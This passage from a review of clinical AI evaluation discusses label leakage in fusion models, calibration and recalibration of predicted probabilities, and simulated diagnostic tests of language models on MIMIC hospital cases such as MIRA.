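| Image and patient data | 0.86 |
| Image, patient data and hospital-process data | 0.91 |

The hospital-process data alone predicted fractures better than the image did, and adding the image did not improve the predictions. Models could also identify the scanner almost perfectly from the image, and could predict whether the scan was ordered as a priority with an AUROC of 0.79. The fracture model might therefore have been detecting the circumstances of the scan instead of the broken bone.

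Badgeley and colleagues tested this by pairing each of the 207 test X-rays that showed a fracture with one that did not, then running the image model on this smaller set. When the comparison X-rays were chosen at random, the AUROC was 0.77. Matching on age and sex hardly changed it, at 0.76. Matching on all the patient data, including symptoms, lowered it to 0.67. Adding hospital-process data, such as scanner and urgency, lowered it to 0.52, which is close to guessing.

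A different hip fracture model, built in Australia by Gale and colleagues, did not fail this way. Its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching. It was trained on about twice as many images, with a higher proportion of fractures, and its images were cropped to the hip joint at much higher resolution. Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match on in the Australian data, so the test was also less demanding.

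The New York study is outdated as a measure of what image models can do. It still matters for research on combined sources, because a higher AUROC after adding hospital data may mean only that the model has learned how the hospital sorts its patients.

### Whether a clue that is available at the time is fair

Timing alone doesn't settle whether a model should use a piece of information. The priority of an order, unlike a discharge code, exists before the scan, so it is reasonable to argue that a model should be free to use it, as doctors do. But *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that avoiding leakage takes more than what its abstract calls a "no time machine rule".

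The objection holds if the clue is available whenever the model runs, the hospital's habits stay the same, and the aim is only to predict well. A program that sorts unread X-rays so that radiologists see likely fractures first can reasonably use the priority of the request. Badgeley and colleagues accept this for systems that act on their own.

A model that depends on the X-ray order works poorly if it is supposed to warn doctors before they suspect anything. At 14:10, nobody has ordered the invented patient's X-ray, so the model lacks its best clue just when a warning would be most useful. Yang, Jiao and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from leakage, because it can occur even when every time stamp is correct. They cite an early version of the Epic sepsis model whose AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning were excluded, although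 a later version lost only about 0.02 in a similar test.

If another hospital X-rays everyone with a cough, the existence of an X-ray is a poor clue to how ill a patient there is. The clue can also become less useful within one hospital when a new guideline changes who gets a scan.

A third difficulty is double counting, because part of an image score may reflect the urgency of the order, which the doctor already knows. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by using naive Bayes to combine the image score with the patient data. This combination had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together.

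Even information that a model can legitimately use can distort a comparison between sources. If a model improves after researchers add radiology reports, some of the gain may come from the fact that a report exists. To show that the content of the reports helps, researchers need a baseline model whose inputs already include whether each patient has a report.

### Tests that an evaluator can run

To apply a time-stamp cut-off, the evaluator fixes the moment of prediction and removes everything that the hospital's computer had not stored by then. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the storage time instead of other time stamps, and want papers to state when each type of variable becomes available. Uddin and colleagues found that fields without a time stamp, such as length of stay, need a separate check. After they removed length of stay, redesigned their model and built stronger baselines,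 the model scored slightly below a standard method for tabular data.

Audits of language models also need to check the answers. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) gives each piece of evidence a random four-character code and releases the evidence in steps. A system that cites the code of an unreleased item must have had access to that item. Systems can still invent results, though. In 4.3% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, the system asserted results that were not yet available.

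In a source-only control, the evaluator trains a model on the suspect source alone, which could be the report, the codes, the hospital-process data or just the ones and zeros that show which sources exist. If that model does as well as the combined one, the other sources are adding little. A nearly perfect score is a warning, but it does not prove leakage, because a source can be highly informative for good reasons. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues say that no statistical method can identify leakage, so someone has to trace how each important variable came into the record. A ranking of the variables shows where to start, as it did with the blood pressure drugs.

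To test a claim that a model gives early warning, an evaluator can keep only the predictions made before the first sign that doctors suspected the disease, such as a relevant test order, and then repeat the analysis with a different sign. Yang, Jiao and colleagues caution that a drop in AUROC does not directly measure how much the model's performance depended on the doctors, because the remaining predictions cover a different mix of patients.

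When software extracts the labels from radiology reports, a model that reads those reports can score close to 1 because its input already contains the answer. This circularity disappears only when the labels come from another source, such as a biopsy or radiologists who read the images without seeing the report. Testing at another hospital doesn't remove it if the labels there are also extracted from reports.

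Laboratory tests can supply labels for some conditions. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* uses laboratory results to define seven conditions, including kidney injury and anaemia, and checks diagnosis codes against those definitions in about 244,000 admissions. But if a model also received those laboratory results as inputs, its inputs would again contain the answer.

Data should be split by patient, so that all of a person's scans, reports and admissions go into the same set. Ramadan and colleagues divided admissions by date, to imitate use on future patients, and then excluded anyone with admissions in the training set from the validation and test sets. This prevents overlap, but it leaves the test set with fewer returning patients, who often have long-term illnesses.

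Repeat patients also affect the margin of error. Shahid and Iqbal's 1,349 test examinations came from 1,136 patients, and two X-rays of one person are not independent evidence. Shahid and Iqbal therefore calculated confidence intervals from 2,000 random samples of patients rather than examinations, including all of a patient's examinations each time they drew that patient. Sampling the examinations separately would probably have made the intervals too narrow.

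## Calibration studies: whether the combined system's probabilities can be trusted

A model with no leakage and a high AUROC or AUPRC can still give doctors misleading probabilities, so researchers have to check calibration separately.

It is unclear how many studies of combined models check calibration, but in two related fields fewer than half do. *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival*, a review of kidney transplant research, found that 70 of 156 prediction model reports assessed calibration. *CT-Based Peritumoral and Perirenal Fat Radiomics in Renal Cell Carcinoma* found calibration curves in 10 of 25 kidney tumour studies, and numerical calibration results in only three.

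### How training can distort the probabilities

Researchers often adjust training to help a model detect rare conditions, and this can distort its probabilities. Shahid and Iqbal predicted five observations from chest X-rays and indications. Because the observations were uncommon, they gave positive examples up to 20 times the weight of negative ones. Such a weight multiplies the odds an ideal model would learn by the same factor. Collapsed lung tissue was present in 10.8% of the training examinations, which gives a weight of about 8.3. An ideal model trained with that weight would give a patient with an average risk of 10.8% a probability of 50%.

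This probably explains much of the poor calibration in the study. The ordinary model that combined two images with the indication had an ECE of 0.279 and a Brier score of 0.158. Giving every patient the average frequency of each observation would have produced a Brier score of about 0.058. The model ranked patients usefully, but its probabilities were less accurate than those averages. Shahid and Iqbal did not correct the model's probabilities afterwards.

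They also tested how individual components of a fusion model affect calibration. They started with a plain "projection" model, which compresses each source into 128 numbers before combining them, and added three components. Gates are learned weights that raise or lower each source's influence for each patient. Random dropping hides the second image and the indication during training, each with a probability of 30%. A consistency penalty pushes the prediction made from the remaining sources towards the one made from all of them.

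| Added to the projection model | AUROC and AUPRC | Change in Brier score | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | No significant change | −0.0071 | −0.0036 |
| Random dropping | No significant change | +0.0026 | +0.0093 |
| Consistency penalty | No significant change | −0.0026 | Not given |
| Random dropping and consistency penalty | Not given | +0.0152 | +0.0297 |

Combining random dropping with the consistency penalty harmed calibration most. The paper gives no AUROC or AUPRC for that comparison, so it doesn't show whether ranking improved. Shahid and Iqbal suggest, without having tested it, that dropping sources changes the mix of inputs the model learns from, and that making two predictions agree doesn't make either well calibrated.

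Their full model, with all three components, is a clearer example of better ranking with worse probabilities. Its AUPRC was 0.025 higher than that of a simpler fusion model of the same size, but its Brier score was 0.005 worse and its ECE 0.010 worse. The AUROCs were almost identical.

A model can rank better without being worse calibrated. Another model, trained with the two images swapped at random, had the highest AUPRC of the fusion models that used no findings or impression, and also the lowest Brier score and ECE. All these models weighted positive examples the same way, however, so the differences in calibration might shrink or disappear once the probabilities were corrected.

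### When the disease is less common than in the training data

Weighting the positive examples imitates a change in how common the disease is, and a real change has a similar effect. Suppose researchers train a model on scanned patients, 40% of whom have the disease, and a hospital then uses it on patients of whom 10% do. The model gives one of them a probability of 50%. The correction is:

corrected odds = stated odds × (odds of disease in the new group ÷ odds of disease in the training group)

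If a model gives a patient a 50% probability of disease, the stated odds are 1. If 40% of the training group had the disease but only 10% of the new group do, correcting for this difference gives odds of 1 × (10/90) ÷ (40/60) = 1/6, or a probability of about 14%. A hospital with a treatment threshold of 45% would treat this patient based on the stated probability but not the corrected one. An alarm threshold that works for one group of patients may also fail to work for another, as happened in San Diego.

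The formula assumes that the groups differ only in the proportion of patients who have the disease. Patients with the disease must have the same range of findings in both groups, as must patients without it, and this is often untrue. If doctors scan only severe cases, pneumonia will be easier to see in the scanned group. Scanned patients without pneumonia may also be more likely to have heart failure or cancer, which can look like pneumonia on an X-ray. The likelihood ratio of a shadow on the X-ray then differs between the groups, so correcting for prevalence alone is not enough.

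Studies restricted to patients with data from every source are prone to this error. Doctors order tests for a reason, so disease is likely to be more common among patients who had all of them. CareBench's main comparison, for instance, left out every stay without a chest X-ray. A model trained on such a group will tend to overestimate risk in patients whose doctors saw no need for a scan. Even within one hospital, an outcome can be much more common in one group than another, as the MIMIC death rates for intensive care and for all admissions show.

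### Calibration when records and X-rays are combined

Fusion can worsen calibration even when the training and test patients come from the same group. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) used MIMIC records and chest X-ray images, without reports, to identify 25 conditions. Adding the X-ray to the record raised the average AUROC from 0.681 to 0.739 but also raised the average ECE from 0.014 to 0.021. The record alone had the lower ECE for 20 of the 25 conditions.

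The deterioration is consistent but small, and much less serious than a fourfold change in prevalence. The X-ray model alone was far worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.094, so fusion avoided most of that error. Two other fusion designs had ECEs of 0.023 and 0.025.

Lechuga López and colleagues also describe severe overconfidence for patients who had a condition, but they base this claim on ECE calculated separately for patients with and without each condition, which is misleading. If 10% of patients have a disease and a model gives everyone a probability of 10%, the model is perfectly calibrated. Yet among the ill patients, the stated 10% is 90 percentage points below the observed 100%. A large gap can therefore simply mean that a disease is rare and hard to detect.

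### Letting the model abstain

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its uncertainty is low enough and passes the other cases to a clinician. With a threshold of 0.5, the model was wrong about three of the ten invented patients, whose probabilities of pneumonia ranged from 0.9 to 0.1. If it abstains on the four patients whose probabilities are closest to 0.5, it makes one error among the remaining six.

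However, a doctor then has to assess four patients in ten, including two of the three who have pneumonia. Abstention also does not prevent errors made with high confidence, such as the one remaining error, in which patient B has a probability of 0.8 but does not have pneumonia.

In *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026) tried to improve abstention with a system called MedCertAIn. It predicts death in hospital, rather than a diagnosis, from the first 48 hours of an intensive care record and a chest X-ray image. The data covered 6,215 stays, all with both sources.

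MedCertAIn replaces a neural network's fixed weights with probability distributions. It combines several predictions, each made with different weights drawn from these distributions. During training, a penalty discourages confident answers on deliberately difficult examples. Most of these are damaged copies of real data, such as blurred X-rays and records with the time order reversed. The others are patients whose X-ray and record seem mismatched, according to a separate model that has learned which X-rays and records usually go together.

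The main measure is selective AUROC. The researchers removed the patients with the most uncertain predictions in steps, from 0% to 99%, calculated the AUROC for the remaining patients at each step, and averaged the results. They compared MedCertAIn with MedFuse, an ordinary fusion model with the same basic structure.

| Input | MedFuse AUROC | MedFuse selective AUROC | MedCertAIn AUROC | MedCertAIn selective AUROC |
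|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray image | 0.615 | 0.569 | 0.632 | 0.567 |
| Record | 0.760 | 0.670 | 0.825 | 0.807 |
| Both | 0.819 | 0.659 | 0.835 | 0.857 |

Adding the X-ray to MedFuse improved its ranking of all patients but slightly lowered its selective AUROC. Adding it to MedCertAIn raised AUROC by 0.010 and selective AUROC by 0.050. Part of that gain came from the training method, because the record-only version was trained on damaged data but not on mismatched pairs. When the version with both sources was also trained only on damaged data, it had an AUROC of 0.832 and a selective AUROC of 0.841, which were 0.007 and 0.034 higher than the record-only version's.

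MedCertAIn was better at choosing which cases to pass on, but its probabilities were not clearly better. Its ECE was higher than MedFuse's (0.043 versus 0.032), while its Brier score was slightly lower (0.100 versus 0.102). Its ECE was also higher for death within three months, six months and a year.

Selective AUROC is also hard to apply in practice. It gives equal weight to performance when the system abstains on 10% of patients and when it abstains on 90%, but a hospital would have to choose one rate that its staff could handle. When few patients die, most confident predictions are of survival. The patients left after many abstentions therefore have similar, low risks and are hard to rank, so selective AUROC can fall even if the probabilities are well calibrated.

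### Language models' confidence

A language model that reads a patient's record as text may have no information about how common an outcome is at that hospital. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested the consequences on MIMIC records. Their software reads the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer, instead of having the model write out an answer.

MedJev predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.926, using data available 24 hours after admission. A conventional model trained on up to 1,000 local cases scored 0.902, and the difference was not statistically significant. But MedJev's predicted probability of death averaged 31%, while only 2.6% of the patients died, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.286. Its ECEs on two sets of medical exam questions were 0.039 and 0.028, so its good calibration on exams did not carry over to patients. MedJev's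 AUROC may also be inflated, because Lee and colleagues had adapted the model using MIMIC's clinical notes, which include discharge summaries.

A model's stated confidence can also be a poor guide to whether its answers are right. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) tested a language model on tables of clinical data. Its average confidence was about 86% without worked examples in the prompt and 94% with them, whether its answers were correct or not. Without examples, its confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors. In intensive care data, *TRIAGE* (2026) found that asking a model repeatedly and counting its answers beat a single stated probability only after about 30 answers.

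Larger models tend to be better calibrated on exam questions. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, GPT-4o was well calibrated, while much smaller models were badly overconfident. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers were generally more reliable than their stated confidence. In *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 answered 82% to 84% of 500 exam questions correctly, and its stated confidence was slightly lower. The MedJev study shows why these encouraging results are weak evidence about hospital patients.

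Giving a model more information doesn't reliably bring its confidence into line with its accuracy. In the tests on clinical tables, the researchers added evidence about which variables had influenced a conventional model. When the prompt also included worked examples, this evidence raised accuracy from 68% to 75%, but average confidence stayed at 94%. The prompted model became less overconfident only because its accuracy had improved.

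In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used real records from 2,000 intensive care patients to test how extra text affected models' estimates of each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. Adding redundant information changed the main model's estimate by only 0.7 percentage points on average. But when the researchers added an earlier risk estimate and changed it from 10% to 90%, leaving the current clinical data the same, the new estimate rose by 26 points.

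When the model received its own previous estimate, its error grew in 46% of later assessments and shrank in 30%. Average error increased in all eight models tested. If staff copied an AI's estimate into the notes, a later run could also double-count evidence by treating that estimate as new. However, the main model's AUROC was only about 0.54, and its Brier score of 0.281 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. A more capable model might rely less on an old estimate.

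Longer reasoning may not improve calibration either. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, revealed the evidence in 1,050 published case reports one item at a time and let the models decide when to answer. Turning on reasoning mode raised expected calibration error (ECE) in all seven models tested, including Qwen3.8-27B, where it rose from 0.31 to 0.74. Much of the increase was probably due to answering too early, because with reasoning turned on the models answered before the evidence was sufficient in at least 94% of cases.

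There is less evidence on radiology text. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found almost no correlation between models' confidence and the accuracy of their radiology explanations for patients, but the models included older ones such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these studies measured a language model's calibration on the same patients with and without the radiology report.

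### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration converts a model's probabilities after training, without changing the model itself. Researchers take patients whose outcomes they know and fit a rule that brings the stated probabilities closer to the observed frequencies. A common rule, called Platt scaling, uses the logarithm of the odds:

corrected log odds = a + b × stated log odds

The number a raises or lowers all the probabilities, and b makes them more or less extreme. The earlier correction for prevalence sets b to 1 and a to the natural logarithm of 1/6, or −1.79.

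Temperature scaling is a simpler version in which a is 0 and b is 1/T, where T is the temperature the researchers choose. If T is 2, a probability of 90% becomes 75% and one of 10% becomes 25%, while 50% stays the same. This can correct probabilities that are too extreme, but not a general overestimate of risk.

A model can need different corrections at different hospitals. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a system that estimates the risk of appendicitis in children. For patients from Regensburg, the calibration intercept a was −2.936, so a stated probability of 50% corresponded to a risk of about 5%. For patients from a second hospital, in Düsseldorf, a was close to 0 but the calibration slope b was 0.513. The overall level of risk was about right there, but the probabilities were too extreme, and a stated 90% corresponded to about 74%.

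Recalibrating MedJev on local cases with Platt scaling reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) for death in hospital from 0.286 to 0.007 and left its AUROC unchanged. With only 50 local cases, the ECE averaged about 0.03 over ten random samples. But 50 admissions would contain only one or two deaths, so a hospital relying on a single sample could get a much worse correction.

A calibration correction fitted to one set of cases may not suit another. When Lee and colleagues fitted a temperature to one set of exam questions and applied it to published diagnostic cases, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.071 to 0.112.

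Platt scaling with a positive b keeps patients in the same order, so it can't correct a poor ranking. Temperature scaling keeps that order too, and it doesn't change which predictions are closest to 50%, so for a single condition the system passes the same cases to a doctor. In the study of 25 conditions by Lechuga López and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the average ECE only from 0.021 to 0.020 and left selective AUROC at 0.705.

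Recalibration also cannot separate patients who have the same predicted probability but different risks. Suppose only half of a hospital's radiologists see the white cell count before dictating their reports. A model that doesn't account for this might give 67% to two equal groups of patients whose true risks are 50% and 67%. Recalibration would give both groups about 58%, which is correct on average but too high for the first group and too low for the second. Recalibrating each group separately would help, but the hospital would need to record what each radiologist had seen and have enough outcomes from both groups.

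The corrected probabilities are also only as accurate as the outcomes used to fit them. If software extracted the diagnoses from the same reports the model uses, recalibration will match the probabilities to the software's labels, including its mistakes. If the hospital later changes its rules on who gets a scan, it will need new outcomes to check the correction and may have to refit it.

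## Simulated cases: language models given the reports, laboratory results and history

A language model can process a history, a list of blood results and a radiology report as one text, without any training on the hospital's own patients. Researchers test this on records of real hospital stays that have already ended, so the model's answers don't affect anyone's care. They hide the diagnosis, supply the rest of the record either all at once or piece by piece as the model requests it, and compare the model's answer with the hospital's recorded diagnosis. In the two largest simulations below, the model receives the radiologist's report but not the image.

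### 2,400 patients with abdominal pain

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making*, built a test that other researchers still use. It covers 2,400 patients from MIMIC who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain: 957 with appendicitis, 648 with cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), 538 with pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas) and 257 with diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). They tested Meta's Llama 2 and four models built on it, all now long out of date. MIMIC's data-use rules kept them from testing commercial models such as GPT-4.

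Each case contained the history and physical examination from the discharge summary, the laboratory results and the radiology reports. Hager and colleagues dropped patients whose history named the disease. They kept only the findings section of each radiology report, because the impression section often contained the radiologist's diagnosis and would have made the task trivial. They replaced any remaining mention of the diagnosis with a blank.

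They were less strict about time. Laboratory results and reports could come from any point in the admission, although only the first result of each blood test was used. A case could therefore include a report dictated after treatment had begun.

To compare the models with doctors, the researchers gave four hospital doctors 80 of the cases, 20 for each condition, with all the information at once. They mixed in 20 patients with other illnesses so that the doctors would not notice that the cases covered only four conditions. The doctors were right about 89% of the time on average, and the models scored 16 to 25 percentage points lower. Most models matched the doctors on appendicitis. Meditron, a model trained on medical text, did badly on cholecystitis because it usually answered "gallstones" without mentioning inflammation.

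Only four doctors took part, and three of them were trainees in Germany reading American records. The trainees averaged 87.5%, compared with 92.5% for the one senior American doctor. The gap between the doctors and the models is too wide for these limitations to matter much.

### When more information lowered accuracy

These models often lost accuracy when they received another source, which an ideal reader would never do on average. Hager and colleagues compared the models' answers given everything with their answers given the history and only one kind of test. For cholecystitis, Llama 2 Chat was 18.5 points more accurate, and WizardLM 16.5 points, when radiology reports were the only test results than when they had everything. For pancreatitis, Llama 2 Chat gained 21.6 points when laboratory results were the only test results.

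A hospital could not have used these gains, because the best single test differed between diseases. A doctor would have had to suspect the right disease before choosing which test result to give the model.

Part of the explanation is that the models could not reliably interpret laboratory results. Hager and colleagues gave them single results with the normal range and asked whether each was low, normal or high. WizardLM recognised high results 24.1% of the time and Open Assistant 77.2%, while guessing among three answers would give about 33%. A model that cannot tell a high white cell count from a normal one gets little useful information from a page of blood results, and deleting the normal results generally improved the diagnoses.

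The models' accuracy also depended on the order in which they received the information. The history always came first, but the researchers tried all six orders of the examination, laboratory results and imaging reports. Under Bayes' rule, the order makes no difference because the likelihood ratios have the same product. But Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by 18.0 points between the best and worst orders. Open Assistant's accuracy varied by at most 7.9 points and WizardLM's by at most 5.4, both on cholecystitis. No single order was best for every disease.

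For appendicitis, by contrast, changing the order of the information changed accuracy by less than one point in all three models. This is probably because radiology reports on appendicitis are unusually explicit, so the models found the answer wherever the report appeared.

Small changes in the question had similar effects. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" raised Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on diverticulitis by 7.0 points and lowered WizardLM's on cholecystitis by 10.6.

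### Newer models on the same patients

In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) ran two newer models on the same 2,400 cases. Both are open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers without sending records elsewhere. The models had to question a simulated patient and request each examination, blood test and report.

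| Model | Tested by | All information supplied | Model has to ask for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Hager and colleagues | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| Open Assistant | Hager and colleagues | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | Hager and colleagues | 65.1% | 53.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhang and colleagues | Not tested | 81.2% |
| Qwen-3.5 | Zhang and colleagues | Not tested | 83.8% |

The best earlier result for an open-weight model was 70.5%, from Google's Gemma-3. The improvement since 2024 is large, even though the 2024 figures are averaged differently, with each disease given equal weight. Weighting by the number of patients raises Open Assistant's score from 54.9% to about 60%, still more than 23 points below Qwen-3.5's. The start of the task was also harder for the newer models, because they had to ask questions to get the history that the older models received in writing.

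The newer models still confuse conditions that resemble each other, mainly pancreatitis with cholecystitis and appendicitis with diverticulitis. They are also less accurate in older patients than in younger adults. On a related set of cases, adding a second model to criticise the diagnosis did not improve accuracy, which was 87.1% with the critic and 88.4% without.

Some of these errors may be due to the scoring. In one case from that related set, the recorded diagnosis was cholecystitis, but the patient also had a very high level of lipase, an enzyme that rises in pancreatitis. The model answered pancreatitis, which the full record listed as a secondary diagnosis. This was marked wrong because the scoring accepted only one answer.

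Diagnosing too early is another failure that persists in newer models. The 2024 models that Hager and colleagues tested often gave a diagnosis without requesting the tests that guidelines require. The reasoning models that Feng, Lu and colleagues tested in 2026 also nearly always answered too early.

Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on the amount and order of information, so their study does not show whether those weaknesses persist on these patients. The closest recent evidence is a test by Restrepo and colleagues, in which misleading reports of earlier scans harmed a small open model's performance much more than GPT-5's. This suggests that stronger models are less easily distracted, but the test involved chest X-ray images and provides little evidence about the effect of order in a long record.

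### MIRA, an agent that orders its own tests

Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues built MIRA, a system that works inside a simulated hospital record, and described it in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026). MIRA runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already old when the paper appeared in June 2026. Its eleven tools offer more than 85,000 options, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.

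A case begins with the patient's main complaint. A second language model plays the patient, using the history and medicine list from the real record. MIRA asks it questions, then requests examination findings, blood tests, cultures and scans. The simulation returns the earliest result of each type, so the patient appears as they did before treatment. MIRA can then prescribe medicines and order procedures before admitting the patient with a diagnosis.

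The 574 cases came from MIMIC and covered eight conditions. Two-thirds involved one of the four abdominal conditions in the older test. The rest involved pulmonary embolism (90), urinary tract infection (49), pneumonia (29) or pancreatic cancer (23). MIRA diagnosed 88.9% correctly. On 311 cases that physicians also worked through in the same simulation, MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly and the physicians 78.1%, a difference of about 30 cases.

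That comparison tests both gathering evidence and combining it. MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood tests available in the record, while the two groups of physicians requested 28.3% and 34.6%, though MIRA did not systematically order more scans. Some of its advantage may therefore come from having seen more results, and the study cannot show who would do better with the same evidence.

Similar evidence appears in the paper's published peer review, which reports that a board-certified physician reviewed 90 of the cases with all the initial data in view and agreed with the recorded diagnosis every time. Ferber and colleagues do not state in their reply whether this physician already knew the recorded answer, which would make agreement easier. But if the cases are that clear once the results are available, the physicians who scored 78.1% probably lost most of their points because they struggled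 with an unfamiliar interface or did not ask for the decisive result.

The scoring was also lenient about detail. The language model that graded the answers marked "choledocholithiasis with possible cholecystitis" (a stone in the bile duct, perhaps with an inflamed gallbladder) as correct for cholecystitis. Physicians checked its grading and largely agreed with it. The leniency applied to both sides of the comparison, so it affects the absolute scores more than the difference between them.

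For the 23 patients with pancreatic cancer, MIRA could read a summary of earlier documents, which might include an outside scan or a biopsy result. Doctors have such documents in practice, but a model that reads a biopsy result has not diagnosed the cancer. Zhang and colleagues left these patients out when they adapted the cases for their study, partly because many had come for further investigation or treatment planning rather than a first diagnosis.

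On the remaining 551 cases, four open-weight models scored between 85.3% and 90.0%, and GPT-5.2 scored 90.7%. These scores are close to MIRA's result with the much older GPT-4o, although the agents were built differently. Either the task requires little more than GPT-4o could do, or errors in the recorded diagnoses limit the score. A review of 181 of the cases gives some support to the second explanation. Physicians who did not know which diagnosis came from the model judged the model right and the record wrong in 4.4% of them.

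### What the reviewers objected to

One reviewer's most important concern was that the comparison group at first had only six physicians, four of them trainees. Ferber and colleagues added four board-certified physicians, who diagnosed more accurately than the first group but still scored below MIRA on most measures. Another reviewer considered the missing code the most serious barrier to the paper's credibility, and the reviewers received the code in a later round.

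One reviewer also objected that every case fitted one of eight single-diagnosis templates, although emergency departments see many people with several illnesses or vague complaints. Ferber and colleagues replied that the patients kept all their other illnesses and medicines, and that MIRA had to name a diagnosis without a list of options. They gave the example of a patient with diabetes whose dangerously high potassium MIRA noticed and treated.

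The reply shows that the patients were not simple, but it answers only part of the objection. Every patient in the test had one of the eight conditions and was ill enough to be admitted. A model that called every pain in the lower right abdomen appendicitis would lose marks only on patients with one of the other seven conditions, because the test excluded the many people whose pain has a harmless cause. Positive predictive value in an ordinary emergency department could be much lower than these scores suggest.

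Ferber and colleagues added 80 constructed cases to test whether MIRA could decide which patients needed admission, and it missed none who did. But all 80 patients had pneumonia or a pulmonary embolism, so these cases do not measure false alarms in people without either condition.

Another objection was that the selection process favored easy cases. Physicians who knew the hospital's diagnosis reviewed 600 candidates, checked whether a clinician could have reached that diagnosis from the first day's information, and kept 574. Ferber and colleagues replied that they removed patients with missing data, not those with an uncertain diagnosis. For example, they dropped some people with pneumonia whose X-ray had been taken elsewhere and never entered the record.

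The 26 exclusions matter less than an earlier filter, which left out patients whose initial diagnosis in the emergency department was completely different from their diagnosis at discharge. This avoids asking the models for a diagnosis that the early evidence could not support, but it also removes the patients whom emergency doctors at first misdiagnosed, for whom a second opinion would be most valuable.

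A reviewer also called the simulated patient "a perfect historian". The history comes from a discharge summary written after the diagnosis was known, so it may present the symptoms more clearly than a frightened person in pain would. Ferber and colleagues checked all 933 conversations between the simulated patient and MIRA or a physician and found none in which the patient revealed the diagnosis too early. They also tried 880 prompts designed to trick the patient into revealing it, and none worked.

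These checks rule out the crudest leak, but the doctor who wrote the summary may still have kept the symptoms that fitted the final diagnosis and omitted those that didn't. A history like that can point to the diagnosis without naming it. The physicians in the study had the same advantage, so this possibility casts more doubt on the 88.9% figure than on the comparison with them.

GPT-4o may have been trained on MIMIC records. Ferber and colleagues could not rule this out because OpenAI does not disclose its training data, and they list it as a limitation. The same doubt applies to the newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested on MIMIC cases.

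### How much of the score belongs to the radiologist

When MIRA requests a scan, it receives the text of a radiologist's report. In a chest CT example from the MIRA paper's supplement, the radiologist describes "dense consolidation" in the upper part of the left lung. In a patient with cough and fever, that phrase comes close to a diagnosis of pneumonia, and the radiologist had done the hardest visual work before the model started.

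The older abdominal cases allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Hager and colleagues removed the impressions and blanked out the disease names, but 791 of the 957 reports on appendicitis (82.7%) still stated that the appendix was dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid. A simple program that answered "appendicitis" whenever it found those words would have correctly diagnosed all 791 of these patients. The three language models that had to gather their own information correctly diagnosed between 74.6% and 82.0% of the patients with appendicitis.

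The program would also raise some false alarms, because a few patients with other conditions probably have reports that mention a swollen appendix. The paper does not count these patients. Even so, the models did no better than a word search at finding the patients who had appendicitis. On the other three conditions, where reports are less explicit, they scored between 33.8% and 48.0%.

A report can still reveal the diagnosis after it has been replaced with a blank. In an invented report that reads "dilated appendix, consistent with ___", the blank shows that the radiologist reached a firm diagnosis, and the other words leave little doubt that it was appendicitis. The leakage audits found the same problem in chest X-ray reports, where removing disease names hardly lowered the scores.

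The way researchers choose patients strengthens the effect. Ferber and colleagues kept a case only if the record contained the evidence that guidelines require for the diagnosis, such as a chest image for pneumonia. This rule favours patients whose scan report or blood results settle the diagnosis, but hospitals also have patients whose scans are ambiguous or not yet read.

In one case counted as an error in the newer study, the recorded diagnosis was diverticulitis, but in every run a model diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of the small fatty tags on the outside of the bowel. Zhang and colleagues traced this answer to the radiology report. The hospital's coding system had no code for the condition, so the coder had used diverticulitis as a substitute. The model's answer was correct, but it repeated the radiologist's diagnosis.

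None of this is a fault if the system is meant to help a doctor after the report has arrived, since doctors use radiologists' conclusions in the same way. But a score of 88.9% then measures how well a model requests and uses other people's findings, so it cannot be compared with the accuracy of a system that reads images. It also doesn't show that the laboratory results and history added anything to the report. Testing that would require giving the model the report alone, which neither Hager and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues did. Their single-test runs always included the history.

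The simulation can give away information before the model reads any report. If MIRA requests a scan that the real doctors never ordered, the simulation returns "N/A", so any other result shows that somebody thought the scan worth doing. A result from a CT of the lung arteries is a strong hint, because doctors order that scan mainly when they suspect a clot. Ferber and colleagues defend the "N/A" as safer than inventing a result, and they are probably right, since an invented scan could contradict the rest of the record. Still, the model benefits from the original doctors' suspicions, as do the physicians who use the same simulation.

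### The same patient at successive moments

A single score for a finished case doesn't show when the answer became obvious. A system tested only at 16:25, when the invented patient's radiology report is finished, might be no help at 14:10.

The remedy is to stop the record at several points and ask for a diagnosis at each one. Brodeur and colleagues did this with 76 real emergency cases in a study published in *Science* in April 2026, comparing a model with physicians at each point. The design prevents later notes from leaking into early answers and measures performance at triage separately from performance once most of the work is complete.

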